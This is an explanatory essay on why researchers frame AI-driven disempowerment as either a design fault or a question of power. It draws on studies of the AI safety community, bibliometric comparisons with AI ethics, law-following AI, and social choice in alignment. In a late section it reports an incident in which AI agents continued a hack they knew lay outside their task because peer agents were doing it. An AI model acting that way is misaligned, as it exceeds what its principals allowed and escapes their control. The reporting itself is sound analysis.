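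Later fieldwork also suggests that developers can change. We Count, a project on inclusive AI, summarises a study in which developers building a machine learning system alternated between excluding and including specialists' knowledge. Working closely with the technology led everyone involved to reflect on how they knew things. Some AI researchers have also deliberately tried to reform the field, as Philip Agre did in Forsythe's day.

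### Forums, forecasts and prizes

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and society, sees her research as a continuation of Forsythe's. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an interview on the podcast Overthink, she says that Forsythe had asked what people thought they were doing when they did AI, and that she herself wanted to ask the same about AI safety, the wider field that includes alignment research. Ahmed began the project in 2022 with four colleagues at Princeton, and they published their main study in 2024.

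Ahmed and her colleagues argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. These groups include effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with a given amount of money or effort, and people who worry that AI could wipe out humanity. Members mostly came from computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from physics and philosophy. The researchers studied how the community recruits people and develops its ideas through forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

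A newcomer may first meet a framing through career advice. In the interview, Ahmed describes how 80,000 Hours compares problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability (how much progress extra work would bring). That is a sensible way to choose a career, but a person's sense of what is tractable depends partly on the techniques she has, so Kaplan's law of the instrument could apply here. A programmer may well see a flaw in a model as more tractable than the distribution of shares in the company that owns it.

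Forecasts and prizes may also encourage the design framing, because both favour what Rittel and Webber called tame problems. A forecasting question needs an answer that everyone will accept on a given date, and a prize needs criteria that judges can apply. People can forecast when an AI system will pass a particular test, but not who should control it. The link to the design framing is an inference, since Ahmed and her colleagues were mainly interested in how the community grows and gains influence.

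On the forums, readers decide together what deserves attention. *LessWrong*, where many alignment researchers publish, lets users vote on posts, and votes from people with a better record count for more. Moderators also check every newcomer's first contribution. According to *From Paperclips to Bombs*, 56.5 percent of the site's users work in computing. An essay about unions can get little attention there if most voters find an essay about training methods more useful, even if none of them are hostile to political economy.

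### How far to trust the outsiders' account

Ahmed and her colleagues observed the forums, forecasting platforms and competitions, and Ahmed also interviewed members. Princeton University's *The Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, a seminar notice, mentions a companion project on alignment researchers' daily work. Research of this kind is a good way to learn how a community operates, but it can't show how unusual the community is. Ahmed and her colleagues chose to describe AI safety in depth and not to cover neighbouring groups. The law and political economy movement also has a blog, student groups and a shared vocabulary, and a similar study of it might find similar habits.

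The researchers were not neutral either. Ahmed calls the public release of ChatGPT a "marketing stunt" and says that institutions quickly fell for "hype" about AI's dangers. The main study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) quotes the issue's editors as arguing that a small group of industrialists limits what computer scientists can say in print. So the power framing was part of the project's design from the start. Ahmed is fair to the people she met, most of whom she describes as "very earnest". But an account of how a community came to believe that AI is dangerous cannot establish whether the belief is true.

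People in AI safety had already noticed some of these habits. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, drafted in December 2022, raises a concern about newcomers who find the arguments confusing but come away believing the conclusions anyway. Outreach that has this effect passes on a framing without the reasons for it.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, a more formal reply published in July 2026, accepts that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and might come to think too much alike. It points out that Ahmed and her colleagues offer no standards for doing better, and proposes a code of conduct. Researchers would have to share their materials, document their methods and disclose the results of attempts to break their systems, so that outsiders could challenge their work. The code would help outsiders catch false claims, but it would do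 less to bring up neglected questions, such as who owns the model, because researchers can document an experiment fully without considering them.

### A field outside the universities

A community passes on its framing more easily when its members rarely have to persuade outsiders. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) described AI safety as a young field with no independent conference. The field has since grown a great deal, mostly outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that companies and non-profit organisations increasingly do the work, and that the field has built its own routes to training, funding and publication.

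The reasons for working on alignment outside universities are mostly practical. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says that until recently most academics thought of alignment as "very fringe". Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, which no computer science department could afford. Academic publishing is also slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compares to three years in other fields. Someone who expects human-level AI within two years will not want to wait that long for reviewers.

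Those reviewers might not help either. Overworked academics have used ChatGPT to do their reviews so often that a leading machine learning conference has condemned the practice. Informal discussion on *LessWrong* is often quicker and more detailed than anything a journal provides.

But speed has drawbacks. Krueger once listed the reasons researchers outside academia gave him for not publishing in the usual places: they were too busy, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. The last reason is the most worrying for work on disempowerment, because many of the relevant experts are in law schools and politics departments. Specialists in language processing already complain that newcomers to AI safety reinvent methods published years ago.

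Funding also comes from a small group. Coefficient Giving, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this and still criticises the arrangement. A funder can influence a field without dictating its conclusions. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, considers the surge of work on the inner mechanisms of models misguided and blames grantmakers and the leaders of Anthropic for it. Two academics joking about the same trend in 2024 noted that students need advisors and funders need grant recipients.

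AI companies filter research more bluntly. A former OpenAI employee describes an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers before publication. Most of their comments were about how a paper would look, and researchers learned to avoid projects that might not get through. Such a process seems unlikely to favour a paper on why the company has too much power. Employees might therefore stop using the power framing without ever having rejected it.

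The separation is incomplete and in some ways shrinking. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years, and university students now want to work on safety too. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Ajeya argues that a scientific consensus on AI risk could form much faster than it did for tobacco or climate change, because AI is developing so fast. One reader told Transformer that its criticisms apply much less to research on AI governance. This is plausible, since people who want to influence a law have to talk to legislators and lawyers.

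Closer ties to universities would not automatically bring in social scientists. People in AI safety who talk about returning to academia usually mean computer science departments and machine learning conferences. Kulveit and colleagues took their argument to one of those conferences, where they could expect careful criticism, but probably not from anyone who studies unions or the history of taxation.

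## Does the divide over AI follow training or something else?

If training explained the divide, most people with computer science degrees would treat disempowerment as a design fault, and most lawyers and economists would treat it as a question of power. Nobody seems to have surveyed both groups. The closest evidence comes from comparing AI safety with AI ethics, a neighbouring field whose researchers study fairness, accountability and the harm existing systems do to people.

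### Two fields that rarely discuss each other

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,775 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. The ethics papers are all those that two conferences have published since 2018. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh gathered the safety papers from an earlier collection, 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

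They rated each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement, which is how directly it discusses the other field's positions, and on integration, which is how far it combines the two fields' concerns. They counted scores of 3 and 4 as high and sorted the papers into four groups by whether each score was high or low. They left out 19 papers whose full text they could not find.

| Kind of paper | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
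|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Altogether, 95.4 percent of the papers were disengaged. A typical coexistence paper consults the public on how a chatbot should behave but does not discuss what safety researchers worry about. One bridging paper argues that separating AI's near-term problems from its long-term ones causes needless conflict. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational. One of them calls worries about losing control of AI "an extremely premature set of concerns". But three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60 percent of the safety papers never refer to the other field.

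The two fields also study different things. Only the ethics papers discuss racial disparity, facial recognition and people's lack of recourse against automated decisions, and only the safety papers discuss catastrophic risk and "backdoors" that attackers hide in a model. As remedies, ethics researchers favour measuring fairness, consulting the people affected and making institutions more open, while safety researchers favour studying a model's inner mechanisms, removing dangerous knowledge from it and monitoring its written reasoning.

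Ethics and safety researchers can differ even on topics they share. Both want AI systems that people can understand, but ethics researchers often want someone refused a loan to know what to change, while safety researchers want developers to be able to monitor and control the model. On governance, ethics papers tend to focus on who is liable, and safety papers on whether the system is reliable.

The two fields engage with each other most often on human values. About 3 in 10 of the bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with 1 in 10 of the disengaged ones. None of the 59 bridging papers deals with making systems robust against attack, but a fifth of the disengaged papers do.

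### How reliable is the 95.4 percent?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model, GPT-6 Luna, to rate the papers. They gave it the full text of each paper with written definitions of every score, and asked for supporting quotations and a short explanation. They then rated 272 papers themselves: all 172 that the model had placed in the three rare groups, and 100 chosen at random from the disengaged ones.

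The researchers compared their ratings with the model's using Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is mediocre. Where they disagreed with the model, they read its explanation and changed their own score if it convinced them. Agreement then rose to 0.68 and 0.62. The first pair of figures better indicates the model's accuracy, because the second partly measures how persuasive its explanations were.

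Mistakes of this kind could badly distort comparisons among the rare groups, since only six safety papers count as confrontational, but they matter less for the main result. Even if the model had classified all 100 randomly chosen papers correctly, it could still have misclassified up to 3 percent of the disengaged papers, or about 100. Reclassifying all of those would still leave more than 90 percent of papers disengaged.

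The definition of engagement matters more. The model was told not to count a shared topic as engagement, so an ethics paper about aligning a chatbot with human values would score 1 unless it discussed AI safety as a field. The safety collection also contains a lot of ordinary machine learning, including a method for robots that handle objects, and its most common "risk" is a poor choice of model. A paper on robot arms has no obvious reason to discuss racial justice. The 95.4 percent therefore shows that researchers seldom discuss the other field explicitly, which is a much weaker finding than that they refuse to.

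AI ethics is also a poor proxy for law and political economy. Some ethics researchers ask whose interests a system serves, as people with the power framing would. But when one of the authors labelled each paper with up to three risks, 843 papers received the label for biased automated decisions, but only 75 received the label for companies capturing regulation, 22 for managing and watching workers by algorithm, and 15 for job losses and unequal wages. Much research on bias uses the design framing, because the researchers measure an unfair error and try to remove it. The comparison also leaves out law reviews and economics journals, where most legal scholars and political economists publish.

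Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 conferences, most of them general conferences on machine learning or language processing. They found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields, and they conclude that the barriers between the fields are more social and institutional than intellectual.

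In the same data, however, 51 percent of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields. Other signs of separation are modest. 16.9 percent of safety and ethics researchers can reach each other through chains of up to five co-authors, compared with 21.5 percent if the labels were random. Co-authorship data also cannot show why researchers wrote together.

Their study still gives reason to doubt that training explains the divide. The two groups publish at many of the same computer science conferences, so many people on both sides probably have similar technical educations. Neither study recorded anyone's degree. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave the mix of disciplines in each field and the influence of funders for others to study.

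### Three crossings

Some people propose remedies that you wouldn't expect from someone in their profession. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer, wants engineers to solve a legal problem. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) point out that people use computers to break the law, and that AI agents as competent as human experts could break it too. They want developers to build agents that refuse illegal orders.

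*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) traces the argument to the law of agency, which covers people who act on someone else's behalf. An employee who breaks the law for an employer is still accountable, which prevents employers from profiting by having others do the harm. An AI agent would have no duty to obey the law unless lawmakers created one and developers built it in.

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, apply the idea to the state. They argue that officials should verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when someone tells them not to, before giving them government power. This uses design to address a problem of power. Kulveit and colleagues worry about losing the officials who refuse to carry out cruel or stupid orders, and O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan would build some of that refusal into the software. But such an agent would still carry out a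 cruel but legal order that a caseworker might quietly delay.

The idea may also require changes to the law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when a person does them but harmful when an AI system does them at superhuman speed or scale.

O'Keefe's proposal fits Kaplan's law of the instrument better than it first appears to, because engineers would do the building but would build to the law, which lawyers know best. O'Keefe's career fits other explanations just as well. LawAI's *Cullen O'Keefe*, a staff profile from the Institute for Law & AI, lists a 2019 law degree from Harvard. In *I'm Cullen O'Keefe, a policy researcher at OpenAI, AMA*, a question-and-answer thread, O'Keefe mentions leading effective altruism groups at Harvard and, before that, studying philosophy and evolutionary biology. Lawfare's *Cullen O'Keefe* lists four and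 a half years in policy and legal jobs at OpenAI after Harvard. O'Keefe's training, values and employer all changed or developed within a few years, so this career cannot show which of them mattered.

O'Keefe is also no longer unusual. LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) reports on a three-day meeting of more than forty scholars from law, computer science and related subjects. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes "legal alignment" as an emerging field of research.

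Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, cross the divide in the other direction by proposing a trade union remedy to people who build AI. Their economic argument is that copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero, and a journalist or scientist who produces it struggles to get paid. The difficulty of finding and combining useful facts has provided some protection. AI removes much of that difficulty, and the gains go to whoever has enough capital to act on what it finds. In the extreme case, which they call a "capital singularity", a few owners or even one would hold most financial and informational power.

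They want people who produce information to pool it and bargain over its use through organisations they trust. This might help with Kasy's insurer, because a coalition of most patients could set conditions that no single patient could. The coalition would need to keep companies from getting the same information elsewhere, and its proponents accept that it could become an unhealthy cartel.

About half of their programme is technical. Competition authorities would promise not to treat the coalitions as illegal cartels, while machine learning researchers would work out how much each body of data contributes to a model, so that the data's producers could tell a good offer from a bad one. Vincent works at Simon Fraser University, Li at the University of Texas at Austin and Prewitt at RadicalxChange, a non-profit organisation. These affiliations don't show what any of them studied, so the paper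 is better evidence that the two framings can be combined than that people can move beyond the framing they were trained in.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier prefers to keep AI's technological and economic problems apart. *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, published on his site, Schneier on Security, in August 2026, treats an AI system that mixes up facts or falls for stupid tricks as a technological problem. It treats who benefits from AI, who pays for its energy and whether it takes publishers' revenue as questions about incentives under capitalism.

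An AI assistant for doctors, for example, could give a doctor more time to listen to each patient. Or managers could use it to give one doctor five times as many patients and dismiss the other four. The software is the same in both cases, and market incentives determine which happens. The remedies are therefore taxes, stronger antitrust enforcement and a legal duty for companies to consider more than their majority shareholders.

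The separation is hard to maintain. The essay lists flattery among the technological problems, then says that developers choose to train models that please their users. An engineer could reduce the flattery, but a company whose users enjoy it has a reason not to ask for that. Still, a technologist did not dismiss market incentives as less important, either here or in choosing remedies. If the divide simply followed professional training, we would expect the opposite.

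These cases show that people can cross, but not how many do, because they stand out precisely for having crossed.

### What else could explain the divide?

At least four explanations compete with training. Each predicts something different about who will adopt which framing.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Training | People with the same education mostly agree, whoever employs them and whatever their politics. |
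| Employers and funders | People's framing changes when they change jobs or grants, and company staff seldom blame corporate power. |
| Political values | People who distrust business blame power whatever they studied, even when they accept the same forecasts as everyone else. |
| Beliefs about AI | People who expect AI to pursue goals of its own worry about design; people who expect an obedient tool ask who holds it. |
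| Division of labour | People name much the same causes when asked, but work on those they can do something about. |

#### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate courses or professional experience in machine learning. Their answers fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to think warnings of catastrophe are overstated and that people can always switch off a bad system. Others saw future AI as an agent that might escape control, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

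On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), AI safety researchers gave an average of 1.29 to the claim that we can always turn off AI that behaves badly. Academics gave it 2.93 and people in industry 2.71. The gap was wider on the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, which safety researchers gave an average of 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57.

People with broadly similar technical training can disagree sharply about what AI is, which counts against any theory that a computing education produces one view of the technology. Field did not survey lawyers or political economists as groups, so we cannot tell how their views would compare. The survey is also small. About 10 percent of those invited replied. Safety researchers made up 9 percent of the sample, or roughly ten people at most, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that supported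 the survey.

Field suspects that sceptics don't know the safety literature. Of respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Field also randomly assigned each respondent one of four short passages to read, and their opinions hardly changed. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that ignorance causes the scepticism.

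People's beliefs about AI could plausibly shape how they frame its risks. Someone who thinks a system might defy its owner has reason to put research on control first, since transferring the system to a better owner would not solve the problem, whereas someone who expects it always to obey has reason to focus on who owns it. One of Field's respondents, who was in machine learning, used the power framing, writing that the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that much of the disagreement in the confrontational papers is about how capable AI can become.

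This explanation works less well for gradual disempowerment, because someone can accept Kulveit and colleagues' argument without expecting any machine to rebel. Capability and obedience are also separate questions. Stead and Hobbs fear AI that is very capable and perfectly loyal to a ruler, while Arbel and colleagues expect autonomous agents and propose a new kind of company. Neither response is what a simple split between tools and agents would lead us to expect.

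#### Forecasts and values

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied how guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a technology interview show, argue about AI. They used several language models to extract the guests' reasoning from episodes released between 2018 and early 2026. The models compared optimists with pessimists and looked for "root" disagreements, which do not follow from another disagreement between the same two people.

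| Kind of root disagreement | About existential risk | About jobs |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 47.8% |
| What is true now | 19.0% | 7.5% |
| What is good or bad | 11.1% | 6.7% |

The last row should be much larger if political values drove these disputes openly. The disagreement between Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio shows why it is not. Both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will spread or end up with a few people, and whether displaced workers will find new work without government help. Koçak and colleagues count both as disagreements about causes. The two men also disagree about how much a society owes to those who lose from a change that benefits people on average, which is a matter of values.

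The concentration of gains is central to the power framing, and evidence could show whether Dalio is right about it. Part of what looks like a political clash may therefore be an empirical disagreement that economists could narrow.

A person's politics can influence which forecasts she finds believable. Someone who distrusts large companies may expect the gains from AI to be concentrated, and will defend that expectation with facts and causal explanations. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why speakers hold their views. Speakers also left more than 40 percent of their value judgments unstated, so the language models had to infer them. And the split between optimists and pessimists about AI is different from the split between the design and power framings, since two pessimists could disagree about whether to blame the software or its owner.

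#### Employers and funders

Employers may influence the divide, but this is difficult to demonstrate. If reviews like OpenAI's discourage papers on corporate power, readers cannot tell from published papers what company researchers believe.

Field's figures give little support to the idea that commercial interest decides people's views. If it did, respondents in industry should be the most impatient with safety work, but they were a little less likely than academics to agree that it slows progress and wastes time (an average of 1.86 against 2.29). However, they made up only 16 percent of the sample, and it is easy to say in a survey that safety is worthwhile. Questions about breaking up AI companies or taxing their profits would have been more revealing, but the survey had none.

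O'Keefe's proposal is ambiguous in the same way. A duty to build law-abiding agents would bind OpenAI, O'Keefe's former employer, so it does not obviously favour the company. But it would not change who owns it.

#### A sensible division of labour

People may work on different parts of a problem without disagreeing about it. A researcher who can find hidden faults in a model should probably do that and leave antitrust law to someone who understands it. This division of labor accounts for much of the silence that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found. Someone writing a paper about measuring fairness may think loss of control is very important and still have no reason to mention it.

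Vincent and colleagues ask regulators to provide legal guidance, machine learning researchers to value data, and interface designers to build tools people can use to manage their data. All three groups would be working on the same diagnosed problem within their own professions.

A division of labour only works if someone combines the results, which requires researchers on each side to know roughly what the other is doing. Most of the papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied never mention the other side's work. Both fields may also neglect some problems. Only six of the 163 papers in the three rare groups deal with how individually safe AI systems could be dangerous collectively, by colluding or by failing in the same way at once. This problem is close to the central worry about gradual disempowerment.

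Kaplan's law is hard to distinguish from this explanation, since both predict that people will work on what they are good at. They differ in what they predict people will name as the main cause of disempowerment. If this explanation is right, a sensible specialist might well name ownership and explain why she works on something else, whereas Kaplan's law predicts that she will name what she knows how to fix.

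### What data would decide?

The easiest test would build on the set of labelled papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have published. Someone could add each author's doctorate, employer and funding source, then see which best predicts the risks and remedies in the paper. The set would also need papers from law reviews and economics journals. Recording employers would take some care because many researchers have more than one. Kasirzadeh, for example, is at both Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind.

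Papers cannot show what their authors left unsaid, so a survey would be needed to find out. It should draw random samples from law, economics, computer science and the AI companies, and ask about politics and expectations for AI along with education and work history. It should also ask separately what respondents think mainly causes people to lose influence and what they themselves work on. If engineers and lawyers named the same causes but worked on different ones, the divide would mostly reflect a division of labour.

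An experiment could test directly whether different beliefs about AI cause the divide. Researchers would ask half the respondents to assume that future AI systems always obey their owners, and the other half to assume that the systems sometimes pursue goals of their own. Everyone would then choose remedies for the same imaginary country. If engineers and lawyers given the same assumption chose alike, their usual disagreement would come from different expectations about AI. If they still disagreed, training or values would be more likely causes, and the respondents' answers about politics could help distinguish between the two.

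The influence of money has to be tested differently, because people choose their employers. Researchers could follow the same people as they moved between universities and AI companies and compare their views before and after each move. Comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed would isolate the effect of money better, because the two groups should have been much alike beforehand. If the winners later wrote less about corporate power than the others, the grant would be the most likely reason.

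## What does the design framing miss?

Critics say that people who describe disempowerment as a design fault tend to treat "humans" as one party and leave open who sets a system's objective and who may change it. The critics add that these people tend to assume somebody will adopt a remedy once researchers have found one, and to measure what is easy to measure, which can make a political choice look like a technical one. Careful engineering can avoid some of these problems, but not all of them.

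### Ten owners and ninety workers

In a hypothetical town of 100 people, 10 own the only company and the other 90 work for it. If the owners automate, each owner gains 90 and each worker loses 5. The owners gain 900 in total and the workers lose 450, so the town as a whole is 450 better off even though 90 of its 100 people are worse off.

Automation is good for the humans in this town if you add up the gains and losses, but they would reject it in a referendum by 90 votes to 10. The town could also automate and divide the proceeds equally.

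| | Each owner | Each worker | Whole town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave things alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Automate, and let the owners keep the gain | +90 | −5 | +450 |
| Automate, and share the gain equally | +4.5 | +4.5 | +450 |

The last two rows have the same total, so a system that maximised the total would rank them equally.

The political theorist Langdon Winner describes a similar case in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). In the late 1940s, University of California researchers began developing a mechanical tomato harvester. It saved growers $5 to $7 a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while production rose substantially. By the late 1970s, mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. As far as Winner knew, nobody had planned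 any of this, and the machine did what its designers wanted.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, states the general objection in terms borrowed from economics. A principal delegates a task to an agent, and an AI system acting as the agent can serve one principal well and another badly. LaCroix therefore says we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what downsides. As we count more people as principals, they have fewer preferences in common, until they agree only on abstractions such as fairness.

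LaCroix then divides the principals into "shareholders", who create, deploy, use or profit from AI, and "stakeholders", whom it affects. The division is awkward, even though the groups can overlap, because shareholders include regulators and ordinary users as well as companies. A clerk whose boss makes her use an AI system therefore counts as a shareholder in it.

Politicians have raised the same objection. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) describes a 2023 British summit that was mostly about dangers to humanity as a whole. Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, asked whether a deepfake was not "existential" for a woman whose abusive partner was threatening her with it.

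Designers have two good replies. First, they don't have to add everyone's power together. Heitzig and Potham's formula, for instance, gives the most weight to the person with the least power. Second, people sometimes do share the same fate. Kulveit and colleagues set questions of justice aside because they are describing a loss that could reach everyone. If AI systems eventually escaped the owners' control too, all 100 people in the town would lose, and how the losses were divided would matter less.

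But gradual disempowerment could go on for years while the owners are still gaining. During that time, anyone who reports only what happens to "humans" will miss most of what is happening. This omission comes from using the design framing carelessly, and a designer can correct it by recording who gains and who loses.

### Who chooses the rule?

A designer with separate records still needs a rule for turning them into a decision. *ToolAlignBench (2026)* studies a simple conflict in which an AI agent working for a company in a regulated industry comes across wrongdoing. The company may want the agent to keep quiet, while the regulator may want it to report what it found. Before engineers can make the agent reliable, somebody has to decide whether it should obey the company or the regulator.

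Kasy's argument about control of objectives is about this omission. An article in The Conversation made a blunt version of the argument when OpenAI was promoting an earlier plan for "superalignment". It argued that treating alignment as a technical problem "puts power in the wrong place", because technologists should not decide which risks and values count.

The most developed reply comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that AI developers already do this, often without describing it that way. When developers train a chatbot on raters' preferences, they turn comparisons between pairs of answers into a single score for each answer. This method treats disagreement among raters as noise around one correct view.

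In the ideal case, with unlimited comparisons, these scores rank answers exactly as the Borda count does, a voting rule from the 18th century. An option's Borda score is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative picked at random. If the 100 townspeople were the raters and wanted what paid them best, the three options would score as follows:

- Sharing the gain would get 95 percent. Everyone prefers it to leaving things alone, and the 90 workers prefer it to letting the owners keep everything.
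- Leaving things alone would get 45 percent, because 90 people prefer it to the owners keeping the gain and nobody prefers it to sharing.
- Letting the owners keep the gain would get 10 percent.

So this training method, which critics accuse of smoothing over disagreement, would favor the workers here. But it can select sharing only if somebody has listed it as an option. If the only options were the first two rows of the table, the town would stay as it is and give up a gain that could have benefited everyone.

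Near-copies of an option can also change which option wins a Borda count, and they are common when a chatbot generates the options. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer answer A to answer B, so A scores 60 and B scores 40. Now add a slightly clumsier copy of B, which everyone likes less than B. A still scores 60. But 40 percent of people prefer B to A and everyone prefers B to its copy, so B's average rises to 70 and it wins, even though nobody has changed their mind. Whoever generates the options therefore has some control over the result. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice (2026)* calls the formula that developers use in this training a "hidden ballot box".

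Halpern and colleagues see this as a reason to use more social choice theory, which makes the hidden rule visible and lets people compare it with others. That is an advantage, but understanding what each rule does doesn't give anyone the authority to choose one.

A system can at least hand the choice back to its users. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gave three AI models two people's ratings of five options and asked for a joint recommendation. In 1,200 cases, two reasonable rules disagreed. One picks the option with the highest combined rating, and the other the option that is least bad for whoever likes it less. These rules also disagree about the first two rows of the town's table. When nobody had said who should settle the trade-off, the models picked an option 93 to 98 percent of the time. When the users had kept that decision for themselves, the models picked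 one only once in 3,600 responses. Almost every time, they instead showed how different approaches gave different results and asked the users which they wanted.

This result is encouraging because a sentence of instructions was enough to change what the models did, but a little worrying because without it they nearly always made the choice themselves. Du's two users were also equals who wanted a joint answer, whereas in the town the owners would probably write the instructions.

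Some researchers would rather avoid a common rule. According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content (2026)*, recent work on "pluralistic" alignment lets different stakeholders set their own targets. That suits a chatbot, which can be blunt with one user and gentle with another, but a company cannot automate a factory for the owners and leave it alone for the workers. Owners and workers could negotiate through AI agents, as Krier suggests, but *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility (2026)* argues that no debate protocol can guarantee a fair collective outcome. In its experiments, the values developers gave the agents also heavily influenced who got what.

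Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling have proposed aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, finds this more plausible than looking for one correct set of values, but argues that people must then define a fair process. LaCroix adds that those with more expertise and information will have more influence over any real procedure.

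Deciding who may change the objective later is just as difficult. Großmann points out that people's values change over time and that AI may help change them. If talking to AI systems every day made people more comfortable with letting AI decide things, a company's product could fit public opinion better each year without any change to the product.

This second omission is inherent in the design framing. Designers can describe the possible rules, prove what follows from each, and build systems that ask before choosing. But someone must have the right to answer, and laws, contracts and constitutions give people that right.

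### Why would the owners agree?

Each owner in the town could pay 45 into a fund, which would exactly cover the workers' losses and leave every owner 45 better off than before. A designer could prove this in a few lines, but the owners would still have no reason to pay, because without the fund they each keep 90.

Sometimes the people in charge will even pay for a worse machine. In the 1880s, as Winner recounts, Cyrus McCormick II installed new moulding machines at his Chicago factory for about $500,000. They made poorer castings at a higher cost than the skilled workers had, and the company abandoned them after three years. McCormick had wanted the machines to break the workers' union, and by then they had done so. An engineer could have correctly reported that they wasted money and still missed their purpose.

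Few cases are as clear as that one. More often, a fault saves somebody money by accident. For example, wrongful denials of food aid can save an American state money. The state's programmers may know how to fix the fault but never get the time.

The strongest reply is that many faults hurt the owner too. Großmann describes an incident this year involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in which AI agents continued a hack they had recognised as outside their intended task. One of them reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". No company wants its agents to behave like that. It is reasonable to assume that someone will install the remedy for faults of this kind, and a lot of alignment research addresses such faults.

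Designers can also widen the system to include the owners' incentives, as Kulveit and colleagues do when they propose taxes on AI revenue. But legislators have to pass the tax, and they have their own interests, including keeping their campaign donors happy. However wide the designers make the system, they need someone outside it who is willing to act.

So the framing itself also leaves this out, at least for faults that benefit someone powerful. The engineering can still be useful. Winner gives the example of buses, buildings and pavements that shut disabled Americans out of public life, mostly because nobody had considered their needs. In the 1970s disabled people organised and made their exclusion a public issue, and engineers began to redesign these things. The movement put pressure on institutions to change, but it also needed people who could design a usable bus.

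### What is easy to measure

Police forces use software to predict crime because they want to reduce it. Nobody can observe future crime, so the software learns from past arrests. LaCroix points out that arrests are a better measure of police activity than of crime. Officers who spend more time in a neighbourhood make more arrests there, and the software then directs them back to it. Großmann cites research showing that this loop can run out of control even if the police accurately record the crime they find, because they don't record crime in places they don't visit.

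Better data can improve a poor measure, but it is harder to deal with an accurate measure that covers only one of several goals. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of software that helps judges with sentencing by scoring how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The law recognises at least seven reasons for punishing people, including deterrence, rehabilitation and retribution, but the score is relevant mainly to one, keeping dangerous people off the streets. A judge who sees the score every day may begin to give the other reasons less weight, even though no legislature has voted for that change.

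The same thing could happen with the measures Kulveit and colleagues propose. Economists can estimate AI's share of GDP more easily than they can tell whether a citizen could still get a bad decision reversed. If ministers promised to keep that share below some level, they would be making a political decision about how much influence people should have, but it would look like a technical standard.

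LaCroix argues that for sufficiently complex goals nobody can measure the degree of misalignment, even in principle, because a reliable measure of misalignment would already be a better objective. This claim is too strong, because a partial measure, such as Anthropic's price comparison between stronger and weaker agents, can be very useful if its users remember what it leaves out.

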